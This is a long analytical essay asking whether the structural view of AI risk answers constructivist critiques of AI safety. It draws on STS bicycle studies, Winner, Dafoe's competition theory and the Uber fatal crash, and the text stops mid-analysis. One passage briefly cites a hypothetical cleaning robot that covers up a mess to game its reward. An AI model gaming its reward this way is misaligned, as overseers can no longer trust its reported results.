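# Does the structural view of AI risk answer constructivist critiques of AI safety?

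## What the critics object to and what the reply claims

AI safety is a field of research and practice that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Science and technology studies (STS) is an academic field that emerged in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of Technology*, its scholars examine how social, political and cultural values affect research and innovation, and how these in turn affect society. People in both fields worry about how technology affects people, but they disagree about where to look for harm.

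In the 2020s a number of STS scholars and writers close to them have criticised AI safety. One of their complaints is that safety researchers study the machine and ignore the institutions that build, sell and regulate it. Yet in February 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers with ties to a University of Oxford centre that studies the governance of AI, wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, "Safety, in short, is not just a technical challenge but also a political one." The two statements may be about different things, but defenders of AI safety think the critics are mistaken. They reply that researchers widened their analysis years ago, so the critics are attacking a position the field no longer holds. The critics want more than one thing, and whether the reply is right depends on what those things are.

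Most of the terms in this dispute go back to the 2019 essay. An accident risk is the chance of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. A misuse risk is the chance of harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as a campaigner who forges a video of an opponent. Taking the structural perspective on any risk means asking how technology changes the incentives and environment of decision-makers, and how these in turn shape the technology. "Structural risk" is a category based on this perspective, covering harms that come mainly from incentives or interactions rather than from one agent's error or malice.

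### Constructivism and the bicycle

The critics draw on constructivism, the view that technologies, and what counts as a risk from them, are partly shaped by social choices that could have gone differently. Constructivists usually argue against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or strongly constrains the shape of society.

The best-known constructivist case is about bicycles. In the early 1880s the ordinary bicycle, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, had pedals on an enormous front wheel, and the rider sat almost directly above the wheel's centre. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker asked which groups cared about this machine and how each group saw it. Athletic young men saw it as fast and manly. Riders can pedal only so quickly, so the only way to gain speed was to enlarge the wheel, and makers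 did. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last of its kind, had a 56-inch wheel. Women and elderly men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebar when the wheel hit a brick. Makers responded to that worry by lowering the front wheel, moving the saddle back and sloping the fork. This line of design produced the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". They mean that people both understand and design an artefact in different ways, and that there is no single best design. The claim about design is more ambitious, because it is easy to show that television means different things in different settings but much harder to show that people could disagree about what counts as a working television set. The bicycle is supposed to support the claim about design, since the two groups wanted different machines and makers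 built both.

On this account, a problem is always a problem for some group, which need not own or use the technology. Pinch and Bijker count the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels, among the groups for whom the bicycle had a meaning. Engineers' views also differed. When the air tyre appeared, some saw a cure for vibration, others saw a way to go faster, and a third group saw an ugly addition that would make small-wheeled bicycles slip even more on muddy roads. People at the time saw rival machines. A historian who knows which design won can draw a straight line from the high-wheeler to the modern bicycle and treat everything else as a detour, but Lawson's Bicyclette, a milestone on that line, was a commercial failure.

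Stephen Hilgartner, an STS scholar at Cornell University, extended this approach from artefacts to dangers in work from 1992. In *The Politics of Risk*, a later lecture, he breaks a definition of risk into an object, a harm, and a causal link between them. Somebody has to choose the object and convince others of the link. His example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate who campaigned against unsafe cars in the 1960s. Nader's risk objects included the Chevrolet Corvair, its built-in tendency to oversteer, the "second collision" (when the occupant hits the inside of the car), irresponsible company officials, and inadequate regulations. All of these can figure in an account of the same death, and each suggests a different remedy and a different person to blame.

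Hilgartner describes the politics of risk as a struggle between two activities. People "emplace" a risk when they show that it exists and matters, or when they challenge the controls on it as inadequate. They "displace" it when they deny or disprove it, or when they introduce controls that are seen as adequate. A manufacturer can therefore stop people from treating its product as a danger without winning any argument about whether it was dangerous, if enough people accept the safeguards.

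The accident perspective makes the system the risk object, the misuse perspective makes it the user, and the structural perspective makes it the situation in which everyone acts. A constructivist would ask who chose the risk object in each case, including the structural one.

### What constructivists do not claim

The dangers can still be real. A rider who hit a brick went over the handlebar whatever he thought of his bicycle. Hilgartner holds that there are no natural disasters, only sociotechnical ones. "Sociotechnical" here means treating a technology and the people, organisations and rules it works among as one system. He draws this point from Hurricane Katrina, and it is consistent with the wind and water being physically dangerous.

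Constructivists follow one rule that can sound like a denial that dangers are real. Pinch and Bijker adopt from earlier sociologists of science the demand that scholars explain true and false beliefs in the same way, by looking at how people came to hold them. This rule of method leaves open whether a belief is true. A sociologist can study how engineers came to agree that a bridge was unsafe and still believe that it is unsafe. But Pinch and Bijker also hold that there is nothing epistemologically special about scientific knowledge, and a reader could fairly take that for more than a rule of method. The criticism of AI safety depends only on a weaker claim, that people learn about real dangers through somebody's description of them and that the description could have been different.

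Critics from the same literature have also set limits on the approach. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), Langdon Winner agrees that social and economic forces shape technology, but objects that this corrective, taken literally, suggests that technical things do not matter at all. Winner is a political theorist and not a constructivist in the narrow sense, so his sharp argument against the vocabulary of risk is not strictly a constructivist critique.

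### Winner's argument against the word "risk"

Winner makes the argument in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). The title refers to a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and sticks to it. Winner uses the rabbit to stand for environmentalists and consumer advocates who enter debates about risk.

Winner starts from the difference between a risk and a hazard. Suppose there is a deep open pit beside the path children take to school. If we call it a hazard, nearly everyone will agree that the person responsible should fill it or fence it. People usually try to get rid of hazards, but they sometimes decide to take risks, as an investor does with capital or a gambler with a stake. Calling something a risk therefore signals a willingness to weigh the possible harm against an expected gain. Campaigners who accept the word also tacitly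 accept that the practice they oppose brings some good by which others must judge it, and that they themselves receive a share of that good, though they may believe neither claim.

Treating an issue as one of risk leads to delay, because participants first try to establish how large the risk is, using the standards of proof that scientists use in research. Winner asks why a judgement about possible harm should need to have no more than a five per cent chance of being wrong, since that standard treats dangerous practices as innocent until proven guilty. He cites a study of people who lived near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist who wrote it concluded that the chemicals might be responsible for much of the apparent increase in chromosome damage, but urged prudence in interpreting the results because he had no contemporary control group. Whoever dumped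 the chemicals had not been held to a similar standard of caution. The participants then weigh costs and benefits, and after that they compare risks, with someone asking why a person who drives a car should worry about a nuclear power station.

Winner objects that industry has for decades introduced chemicals and machines with little regard for harm, so existing practice has become the standard and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change it. He compares the campaigner to a newcomer in Las Vegas who sits down to a poker game with a stacked deck, though he adds that nobody need have stacked it on purpose. He praises much of the research on risk and denies that selfish economic interests have corrupted the field.

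Winner's argument relies on ordinary usage, which is looser than he allows. People talk about the risk of an earthquake, though nobody expects to gain from one. The argument works better for technologies, which usually have a promoter who promises benefits. Winner also grants an exception where the uncertainty is so great that "risk" is the right word, as in the early worry about accidents with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Safety researchers who worry about AI systems that do not exist yet could reasonably claim the same exception. It would not cover harm that has already happened, such as a hiring system rejecting people because of their sex, since describing that harm requires no probability.

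Winner had a worry about the exception too. He feared that because people first discussed gene splicing as a risk, they would keep doing so even after the question became whether humans should direct their own evolution, which is not mainly a question about accidents. The equivalent for AI would be a debate about who should hold the power that such systems confer, conducted entirely in terms of whether the systems are safe. The structural perspective only partly helps here, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to consider more causes but still framed the subject as risk.

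### Four objections

These texts contain several different complaints, and an answer to one may leave the rest standing.

The scope objection is that AI safety looks at the machine and leaves out organisations, markets and states. William Freudenburg's *Nothing Recedes Like Success?* (1992) provides a precedent from the study of older technologies. It observed that social scientists usually had a role only in managing risks or communicating them to the public. Risk assessors were much slower to use social science in the assessment itself, including estimates of how likely and how severe an accident would be. This is a complaint about accuracy. If tired crews and budget cuts raise a plant's failure rate, a calculation that leaves them out will be wrong. A safety researcher can therefore accept the whole objection without changing their views about values.

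The framing objection does concern values. Deciding what counts as a harm, and how much of it is acceptable, is a value judgement, but risk analysts present it as a finding. Sheila Jasanoff, another STS scholar, argued in 1999 that ideas of risk embody cultural values about agency, causation and uncertainty, and that experts build these values into their formal methods. An analyst who counts deaths but not lost livelihoods has made a value judgement that more data will not remove. Winner's argument is also a framing objection, because it objects to the frame of risk as a whole.

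The fixed-structure objection is that safety researchers treat competition and incentives as given conditions, although identifiable actors made them and could change them. Constructivists have had to think about structure too. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later paper on Pinch and Bijker's approach, adds concepts from organisational sociology and political economy to show how structures influence design. Both sides therefore accept that structures exist, but they disagree over whether analysts describe them as outside human control or as something people keep in place.

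The authority objection is that the way a risk is described decides whose expertise counts and who gets to manage it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point when they observed that people who worry about misuse look for lessons from experts in fields such as biotechnology, while people who worry about accidents turn to machine-learning engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians to be involved too. This would bring in more kinds of expert, but it leaves open what part non-experts should have.

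An example shows that the objections are independent. Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI model, and each cuts its testing short because it expects the other to release first. An analyst reports that the rivalry makes an unsafe release more likely, and recommends faster tests. The report covers markets, so it answers the scope objection. But it treats the race as a fact of nature. It doesn't mention that boards set the release dates, that investors set the terms on which the companies raise money, or that a legislature could require a minimum period of testing. The analyst could add all that and still count only large-scale loss of life as harm, and call a certain probability of it tolerable without explaining why. Even if the analyst fixed this too, the companies' own staff might still be the only people who decide whether the tests were good enough.

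### What would count as an answer

It is fairer to both sides to set the tests before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, critics could prolong the argument indefinitely by raising a new objection whenever one is met, and defenders could end it too soon by citing any paper that mentions institutions.

| Objection | What a text or practice must contain | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An organisation, market or state among the causes of a harm, with an account of how a change there would alter the chance or size of the harm | A remark in the introduction that social context matters |
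| Framing | A statement of which outcomes count as harm and how much of it is acceptable, with reasons, and with some account of what a different choice would change | A numerical threshold with no argument for the number |
| Fixed structure | The names of those who created or maintain a pressure, a decision by which they could change it, and a serious examination of that decision | A model of a race whose only lesson is how to race more carefully |
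| Authority | A part in defining the risk for people other than the developers and the experts they choose, with some power to change what happens | A consultation after the developers have settled the terms |

Under the scope test, which follows Freudenburg, an assessment must include social causes where they can change its result. For the framing test, Winner's argument suggests that the analyst should also consider going without the technology, or without some use of it. The authority test applies mainly to practices, because an article cannot distribute power. Its authors can say who should have power and why, which would be a partial answer.

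An objection can also be wrong. A safety researcher might argue that experts ought to decide how much testing a dangerous system needs, and that a wider public would decide worse. That could be a good reason to dismiss the authority objection, but it would not show that the structural perspective had already answered it. Defenders need to show that it had if they want to call the critics out of date.

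### The reply at its strongest

A weak form of the reply only quotes the sentence from 2019. That is weak evidence about the field, because one essay can be ahead of its field, and researchers can cite it for years without changing what they do. The strong form rests on two premises.

One claim in the reply is that the field widened from about 2019, as safety researchers extended their analysis from machines and the people who misuse them to the incentives and institutions around both. For this to be true, enough researchers must have done so early enough that a critic writing in the 2020s should have come across their work. It can be true even if some researchers did not and technical work continued.

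The other premise is that the widening covers what the critics ask for. This premise is stronger than critics may expect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask how AI systems affect the environments and incentives in which people make decisions, and how these in turn affect decisions about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes STS as studying how society and technology influence each other, so on a quick reading the two programmes look the same.

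They differ in one word, since the encyclopedia entry is about values and the essay is mostly about incentives. An analyst can study incentives, but not values, while taking for granted what everyone wants and which outcomes would be bad. So the resemblance is good evidence that the structural perspective can meet the scope objection. It is weaker evidence on framing, and it does not settle whether researchers treat incentives as fixed or whom they allow to decide.

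Either premise could be true without the other. Researchers might have widened their analysis but still missed most of what the critics ask for, or the structural perspective might be adequate as an idea but little used in AI safety. The premises also need different evidence. Whether the field widened depends on when the work appeared, how many researchers took up the idea, and which work was available to the critics. Judging coverage requires checking what safety researchers, companies and regulators produced against the four tests.

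## 2015 to 2019: The argument for looking at incentives and institutions

### Dafoe and the constructivists

Allan Dafoe was arguing with constructivists long before he and Zwetsloot wrote about AI risk. He started his doctorate at Cornell University, in one of the leading constructivist departments, and his list of publications includes a 2006 conference paper on personal archives, written with Trevor Pinch of the bicycle study and six others. In February 2025, by then at the AI company Google DeepMind, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had wanted to explain long-run trends during those years, such as the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, or the return of the German and Japanese economies to their old growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. As he remembers it, people in his department replied that this was technological determinism and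 that nobody serious believed in it.

Dafoe replied in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), published in one of the field's own journals, *Science, Technology and Human Values*. He argued that scholars mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading STS journals. This search would miss scholars who held the view but described it in other words, so it probably understates how much support the view had.

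The phrase covers several claims, and constructivists would accept some of them. Builders can put political aims into a design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. People also find it hard to leave a system once they have paid for it, so a city that has spread out around the car rarely becomes one for pedestrians. The two sides disagree about whether large-scale history follows paths that nobody chose.

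Dafoe thought that each side could be right at its own scale. Scholars who study particular decisions, by interviewing engineers or reading their letters, tend to find ideas, dead ends and choices, while those who compare centuries tend to find regularities. He explained this to 80,000 Hours with an imaginary science of waves, in which some researchers study wind and others study stones thrown into water. Both groups laugh at a colleague who has noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real, although the colleague can't explain what causes it.

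The comparison with tides is a good defence of taking patterns seriously before anyone can explain them. It describes history less well, because an arms race, unlike a tide, depends a great deal on what each government believes about the other. Dafoe accepted that someone who points to a pattern owes an explanation of how it comes about.

### How competition removes what does not keep up

Dafoe called his explanation "military–economic adaptationism". Technology opens a door, he told 80,000 Hours, but "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." When a new technology appears, any group is free to adopt it, ignore it or ban it. Suppose one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. It can then use its added resources to expand, buy out others or threaten them. Eventually, the groups that abstained either adopt the technology too or lose resources to those that did.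 The arrangements that survive are the competitive ones, whether or not anybody preferred them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over their societies as AI spreads, summarises his position as the view that competition constrains outcomes at a large scale, even if everyone is locally and temporarily free to make uncompetitive choices. How much it constrains them depends largely on how long people can keep making those choices.

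In an invented example, two states begin with economies of the same size. One adopts a technology and grows at 3% a year, while the other bans it and grows at 2%. After ten years the first economy is about 10% larger, a gap the second state can easily tolerate. After 70 years the first has grown to 7.9 times its original size and the second to 4.0 times, so the first is about twice as large. If both had been spending 5% of output on their armed forces, the state with the ban would now have to spend about 10% to match its neighbour. After 200 years the first economy is seven times as large. Nothing has gone wrong inside the slower state, and it is in danger only because its neighbour has grown faster.

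Dafoe presented this as one case of a more general theory, in which something always selects among technologies and ways of life, but what does the selecting varies. Constructivist accounts fit into the theory as other cases. In Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle, riders selected among designs according to their preferences, and their choices did not threaten any state's survival. Military and economic competition selects among larger things, such as how a country organises its industry. Dafoe placed the natural environment above this competition, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil.

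Dafoe did not claim that what survives competition is good. In 2024 he, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel published a follow-up about states, which argues that even a technology that looks beneficial can lower well-being if it makes unequal states better competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the follow-up's line that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

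Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until, in his telling, people forgot how. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and handed over white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government under the emperor set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

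Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he chose this case because it is unusually clean. But a constructivist can also find a lot of support in it. A policy that lasts two hundred years is not obviously a failure, and Japan was an island, which gave it more time than a state on the steppe would have had. The American government also sent Perry with the explicit purpose of opening Japan to trade, so what looked like structural pressure to Japan was a decision made in Washington, not an automatic result of uneven growth. Dafoe partly concedes this when he says Japan's choice would last as long as the West would "choose to not force" another way on it.

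The same pressure also produced different results in different places. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state successfully while Qing China, which Western powers also threatened, failed. Dafoe's mechanism allows for this, because it predicts that groups that don't adapt will lose. But it doesn't predict which groups will adapt in time, and that is mostly what people in a particular country care about.

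His second example is weaker. Drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive in the Second World War and the country moved to a national grid. But Parliament had legislated for a national grid in 1926, in peacetime. Cost clearly mattered, but war's role is much less certain.

### Who makes the competition?

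Many constructivists object to determinism on moral as much as factual grounds. STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019) quotes an STS scholar's complaint that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use." If technology develops outside society, workers and citizens can do little about it. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what resists them, or they will spend their energy where the system offsets it. Both points can be true. An executive who says "we had no choice" may be making an excuse and also be right that a rival would have done the same thing a month later.

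Dotson (2015), an STS scholar who describes determinism as antidemocratic, cited Dafoe's article the year it came out, so at least one person in STS had read it. He listed it among recent work on the social processes that lead people to believe certain technologies are unavoidable. This is a slightly odd use of the article, because Dafoe thought that belief was often correct.

The belief matters because of a difficulty that Dafoe admits in his theory. Wars are rare, so if competition shapes societies it must do so mostly through anticipation. He calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one, crashing it and building another. Governments similarly imagine what a rival would do to them and adapt before it happens. But Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that one can equally well say an ideology of capitalism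 or military greatness is driving their behaviour. He calls this a methodological challenge, and it is a serious one. In the late 1950s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many American politicians believed it was behind, and the country built more missiles partly for that reason. A historian could attribute the buildup to the real rivalry between the two countries or to the mistaken belief, and Dafoe's theory gives no way to choose between these explanations.

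The best-known constructivist argument about competition between states predates Dafoe's article. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states, does not by itself force every state to arm itself and trust nobody, as some of his colleagues had concluded. Two states that meet under anarchy have no reason yet to be enemies. They become enemies or friends through what each does and how the other interprets it, and after enough hostile encounters they settle into habits of suspicion that seem inevitable. American military power, for example, means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours of the United States.

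Wendt's argument applies directly to the two economies. Dafoe's mechanism works only if the richer state uses its advantage, or at least if the poorer one fears that it will. We can calculate the ratio of two to one, but we can't tell from it whether the larger neighbour is a threat.

Wendt did not think a state could simply decide to be safe. He accepted that a single aggressor can force others to defend themselves, especially if it appears before they have learned to trust one another, and that once a system of mutual suspicion exists, each member has to treat it as a fact. So he and Dafoe agree that one state acting alone may have very little choice. They disagree over whether states acting together could have made, and could still make, a different system. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt even argued that anarchy tends to make war more destructive, and that this tendency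 and people's struggle for recognition will eventually produce a global monopoly on organised violence. That is a strongly deterministic claim, although Wendt is a constructivist, and it predicts the end of the military competition on which Dafoe's mechanism relies.

Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. When Rob Wiblin asked him in an 80,000 Hours interview whether Britain really chooses its housing policy for fear of a French invasion, Dafoe replied that worries about national security still strongly influence domestic politics. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than the one about Perry's gunboats. There is also some evidence that societies could take different technological paths even when competition was fiercer. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter essay by criticalmaas, collects surprising cases of this from before the modern period and concludes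 that more paths were viable than people assume, though criticalmaas is unsure how much this shows about the present.

Overall, Dafoe has the stronger case on whether large-scale constraints exist, and the constructivists on whether anyone made them. But most AI developers are companies, which, unlike states, compete under governments that can change the rules for all of them at once. A theory of how states lose to other states therefore cannot be applied to companies without accounting for what governments do.

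### Accidents in 2016, misuse in 2018

AI safety researchers were mostly working on something narrower in these years. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues traced accidents to the poor design of machine-learning systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, cover up a mess because its reward depended on not seeing any, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. They sorted such failures into five research problems, all of which concern how engineers specify, supervise and train a system. They mentioned that other people were working on fairness, privacy, abuse and the economic consequences of machine learning, but their robot example leaves out the manufacturer and any pressure it might face to meet a launch date.

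*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dealt with misuse, whereas the earlier paper had dealt with accidents. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors, including Dafoe and Amodei, examined how attackers might use AI against computer systems, against people and property, and in politics. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, and to make new ones possible. They asked researchers to take seriously that their work could be used for good or harm, and to learn from fields such as computer security that had already faced this problem.

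The report also explicitly excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when people without malicious aims interact, for instance when competing groups cut corners on safety. It described these dangers as real and urgent but outside its scope. A critic who read these two publications in 2018 could fairly have complained that they looked only at the machine and the people who misuse it, but would have been wrong to conclude that safety researchers had never thought of anything else.

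### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe addressed much of what the 2018 report had left out. They wrote in February 2019 that dividing risks into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach in the field, so the critics' description has some support from people who wanted to change that approach. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, which is either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then choose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

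Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the railways of 1914. On one well-known interpretation, European armies depended on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Leaders, who were unsure of one another's intentions and mostly thought they were defending themselves, therefore had little time to wait. The trains ran as their designers had intended, and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped cause and widen the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019), published later that year, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. This is easy to do with the railway story, since general staffs wrote the timetables and could have written others.

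Zwetsloot and Dafoe used examples like this to draw a rough test of whether changing one agent would greatly reduce the chance of harm. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents expect that it would. They imagine changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, or making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations such a change would not greatly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

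A change that affects every firm can reduce risk much more than one firm's caution. Suppose ten firms each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous product, and one release is enough to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is then about 89%. If one firm becomes perfectly careful, that chance falls only to 87%. If a change affecting all ten firms lowers each firm's chance of a release to 2%, the chance of disaster falls to 18%.

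The calculation also exposes a weakness in the test, which is that the result depends on whom the analyst has already chosen to count as an agent. Whoever could bring about the change for all ten firms, perhaps a legislature or an insurer they all depend on, is an agent too. If the analyst counts only the firms, no single agent matters much and the risk looks structural, but once the legislature is included, one agent's behaviour makes most of the difference. Constructivists want people to notice this kind of choice.

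### Effects in both directions

The essay's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. A state with a second-strike capability deters attack because it can still retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Its submarines and mobile missiles survive because the enemy cannot find them all, but AI might change that by improving how data is collected and processed. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI could therefore make war more likely even if it were never used on the battlefield. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that nobody yet knows how plausible this is. They see a similar pressure in cyber conflict, where states may break into one another's networks in advance if attack becomes easier than defence.

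To illustrate the other direction, they use two examples. The first is a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018, which they trace partly to commercial and career pressure. The second is autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that such weapons could fail dangerously. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the speed of the adversaries' machines put American forces at a disadvantage. His reasoning follows the mechanism Dafoe described in 2015, including the role of anticipation.

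The essay is less fatalistic than the mechanism, though. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives through regulation and liability, and that the usual obstacle is regulators' lack of money and competence. There is no such authority between countries, so states need agreements. These require a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, ways to monitor those lines, and credible punishment for crossing them. States have sometimes managed this "at least for a while", they say, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, but the Montreal Protocol is still in force, which is hard to explain if the 2015 mechanism holds in its strictest form.

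They argued for bringing in social scientists and historians because these scholars study how outcomes such as climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They also criticized social scientists outside economics for being slow to pay attention to AI. They did not mention STS, although Dafoe had published in an STS journal four years earlier.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in a model that a city can become sharply segregated even if nobody wants that result and each household has only a mild preference for neighbours like itself. But in the United States, many people wanted segregation. Officials also wrote it into law, and from the 1930s a federal agency refused to insure mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. An analyst who expects outcomes that nobody intended could study household preferences and overlook what officials did.

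### The essay against the four tests

The essay does well on scope. It names markets, careers, regulators and the absence of a world government as causes of harm, and explains how different rules would lower the risk. Freudenburg would have wanted a numerical estimate that included these causes. The essay doesn't give one, but it would be unreasonable to demand that from a short essay for policy readers. A critic who wrote after February 2019 that no one in AI safety had considered institutions was mistaken.

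It does much less to address framing. Beyond security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy as potential negative outcomes, and give a mechanism for each. For monopoly, they identify a beneficiary, since AI may favour big companies. For labour displacement, they say that AI may make it attractive to substitute capital for labour, but they don't say for whom. The employer gains, customers may gain from lower prices, and the worker loses a job, so whether the change counts as a harm, and how large, depends on whose interests the analyst weighs and what the worker receives in return. For privacy, they mention that data becomes easier to collect and sell, but they don't identify who collects or sells it. They also don't say how much of any of these outcomes would be acceptable.

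This may be partly because the example of nuclear war shapes the essay. Nearly everyone loses in a nuclear war, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe can conclude that structural risks are collective risks and that even competitors can find mutual gains. But a monopolist gains nothing from ending its monopoly, while the people who pay its prices do. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to a hypothetical "optimal regulatory scheme" for the world, they don't say whose losses the optimum would count. They do recognise that states must agree on how to define the problem and where to draw lines, which is a start, but they treat that agreement as a practical hurdle, and a constructivist would treat it as most of the subject. Dafoe did turn to the question of who gains soon afterwards, as a co-author of *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which is about distributing the benefits of AI.

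The essay only partly answers the charge that it treats structure as fixed. It does not present competition as a fact of nature, since its whole purpose is to persuade people that they can alter incentives. In the Uber case it identifies the people under pressure and the new chief executive they wanted to impress. But it does not trace any large pressure back to the people who maintain it, or consider what would happen if they decided otherwise. Its account of the arms race includes adversaries but no arms manufacturers or defence ministries. The treaties show that states have sometimes held back from a technology, which is close to the option of going without that Winner wanted people to consider. Yet the essay does not discuss any use of AI that a society might refuse for its own reasons, whatever its rivals did.

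It answers the authority objection least well. Legislatures and courts, and through them voters, have a part in controlling the risks, so developers are not the only people with power. But the wider discussion that Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask for is still among experts, with no mention of the workers who might lose their jobs or the people whose data companies would sell. In 2019 Dafoe and Baobao Zhang also published a survey of American attitudes to AI. Officials can learn from a survey which dangers worry people, but respondents do not choose the questions.

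## 2018 to 2023: One fatal crash explained in four ways

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their main example of how incentives can make an AI system dangerous. They published nine months before the official investigation ended, so readers can check their account against its findings.

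The investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that determines the causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame. The facts below about the car come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a route that Uber's cars had driven some 50,000 times. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software used an object's type to help predict its path, so how it classified her mattered a great deal.

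| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternates between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
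| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and a plan for gradual slowing begins |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she had been moving steadily across the road. Even if it had recognised her, it might not have predicted her path. It assigned likely goals to many objects, such as following a lane, but did not assign pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of reaching the other side. It could have worked out her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

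Uber had also restricted emergency braking. When the software detected a danger that called for hard braking, it waited one second without alerting the human operator, in case the detection was false or the operator took over. If, after that second, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

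The Volvo had its own emergency braking too, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product. But a British research group restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a lot.

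### Checking the 2019 essay

Zwetsloot and Dafoe rejected commentators' first explanation, that the car's vision was "brittle", pointing out that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. In their account, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. The engineers hoped to impress their new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

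The essay was right that engineers' decisions about braking mattered, but wrong to treat perception as a false lead. The car did detect something in time, and Uber told the NTSB that it held back braking because of false alarms. But the software misclassified Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. On a rough calculation, if the software had braked as hard as those limits allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency, without the one-second wait, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

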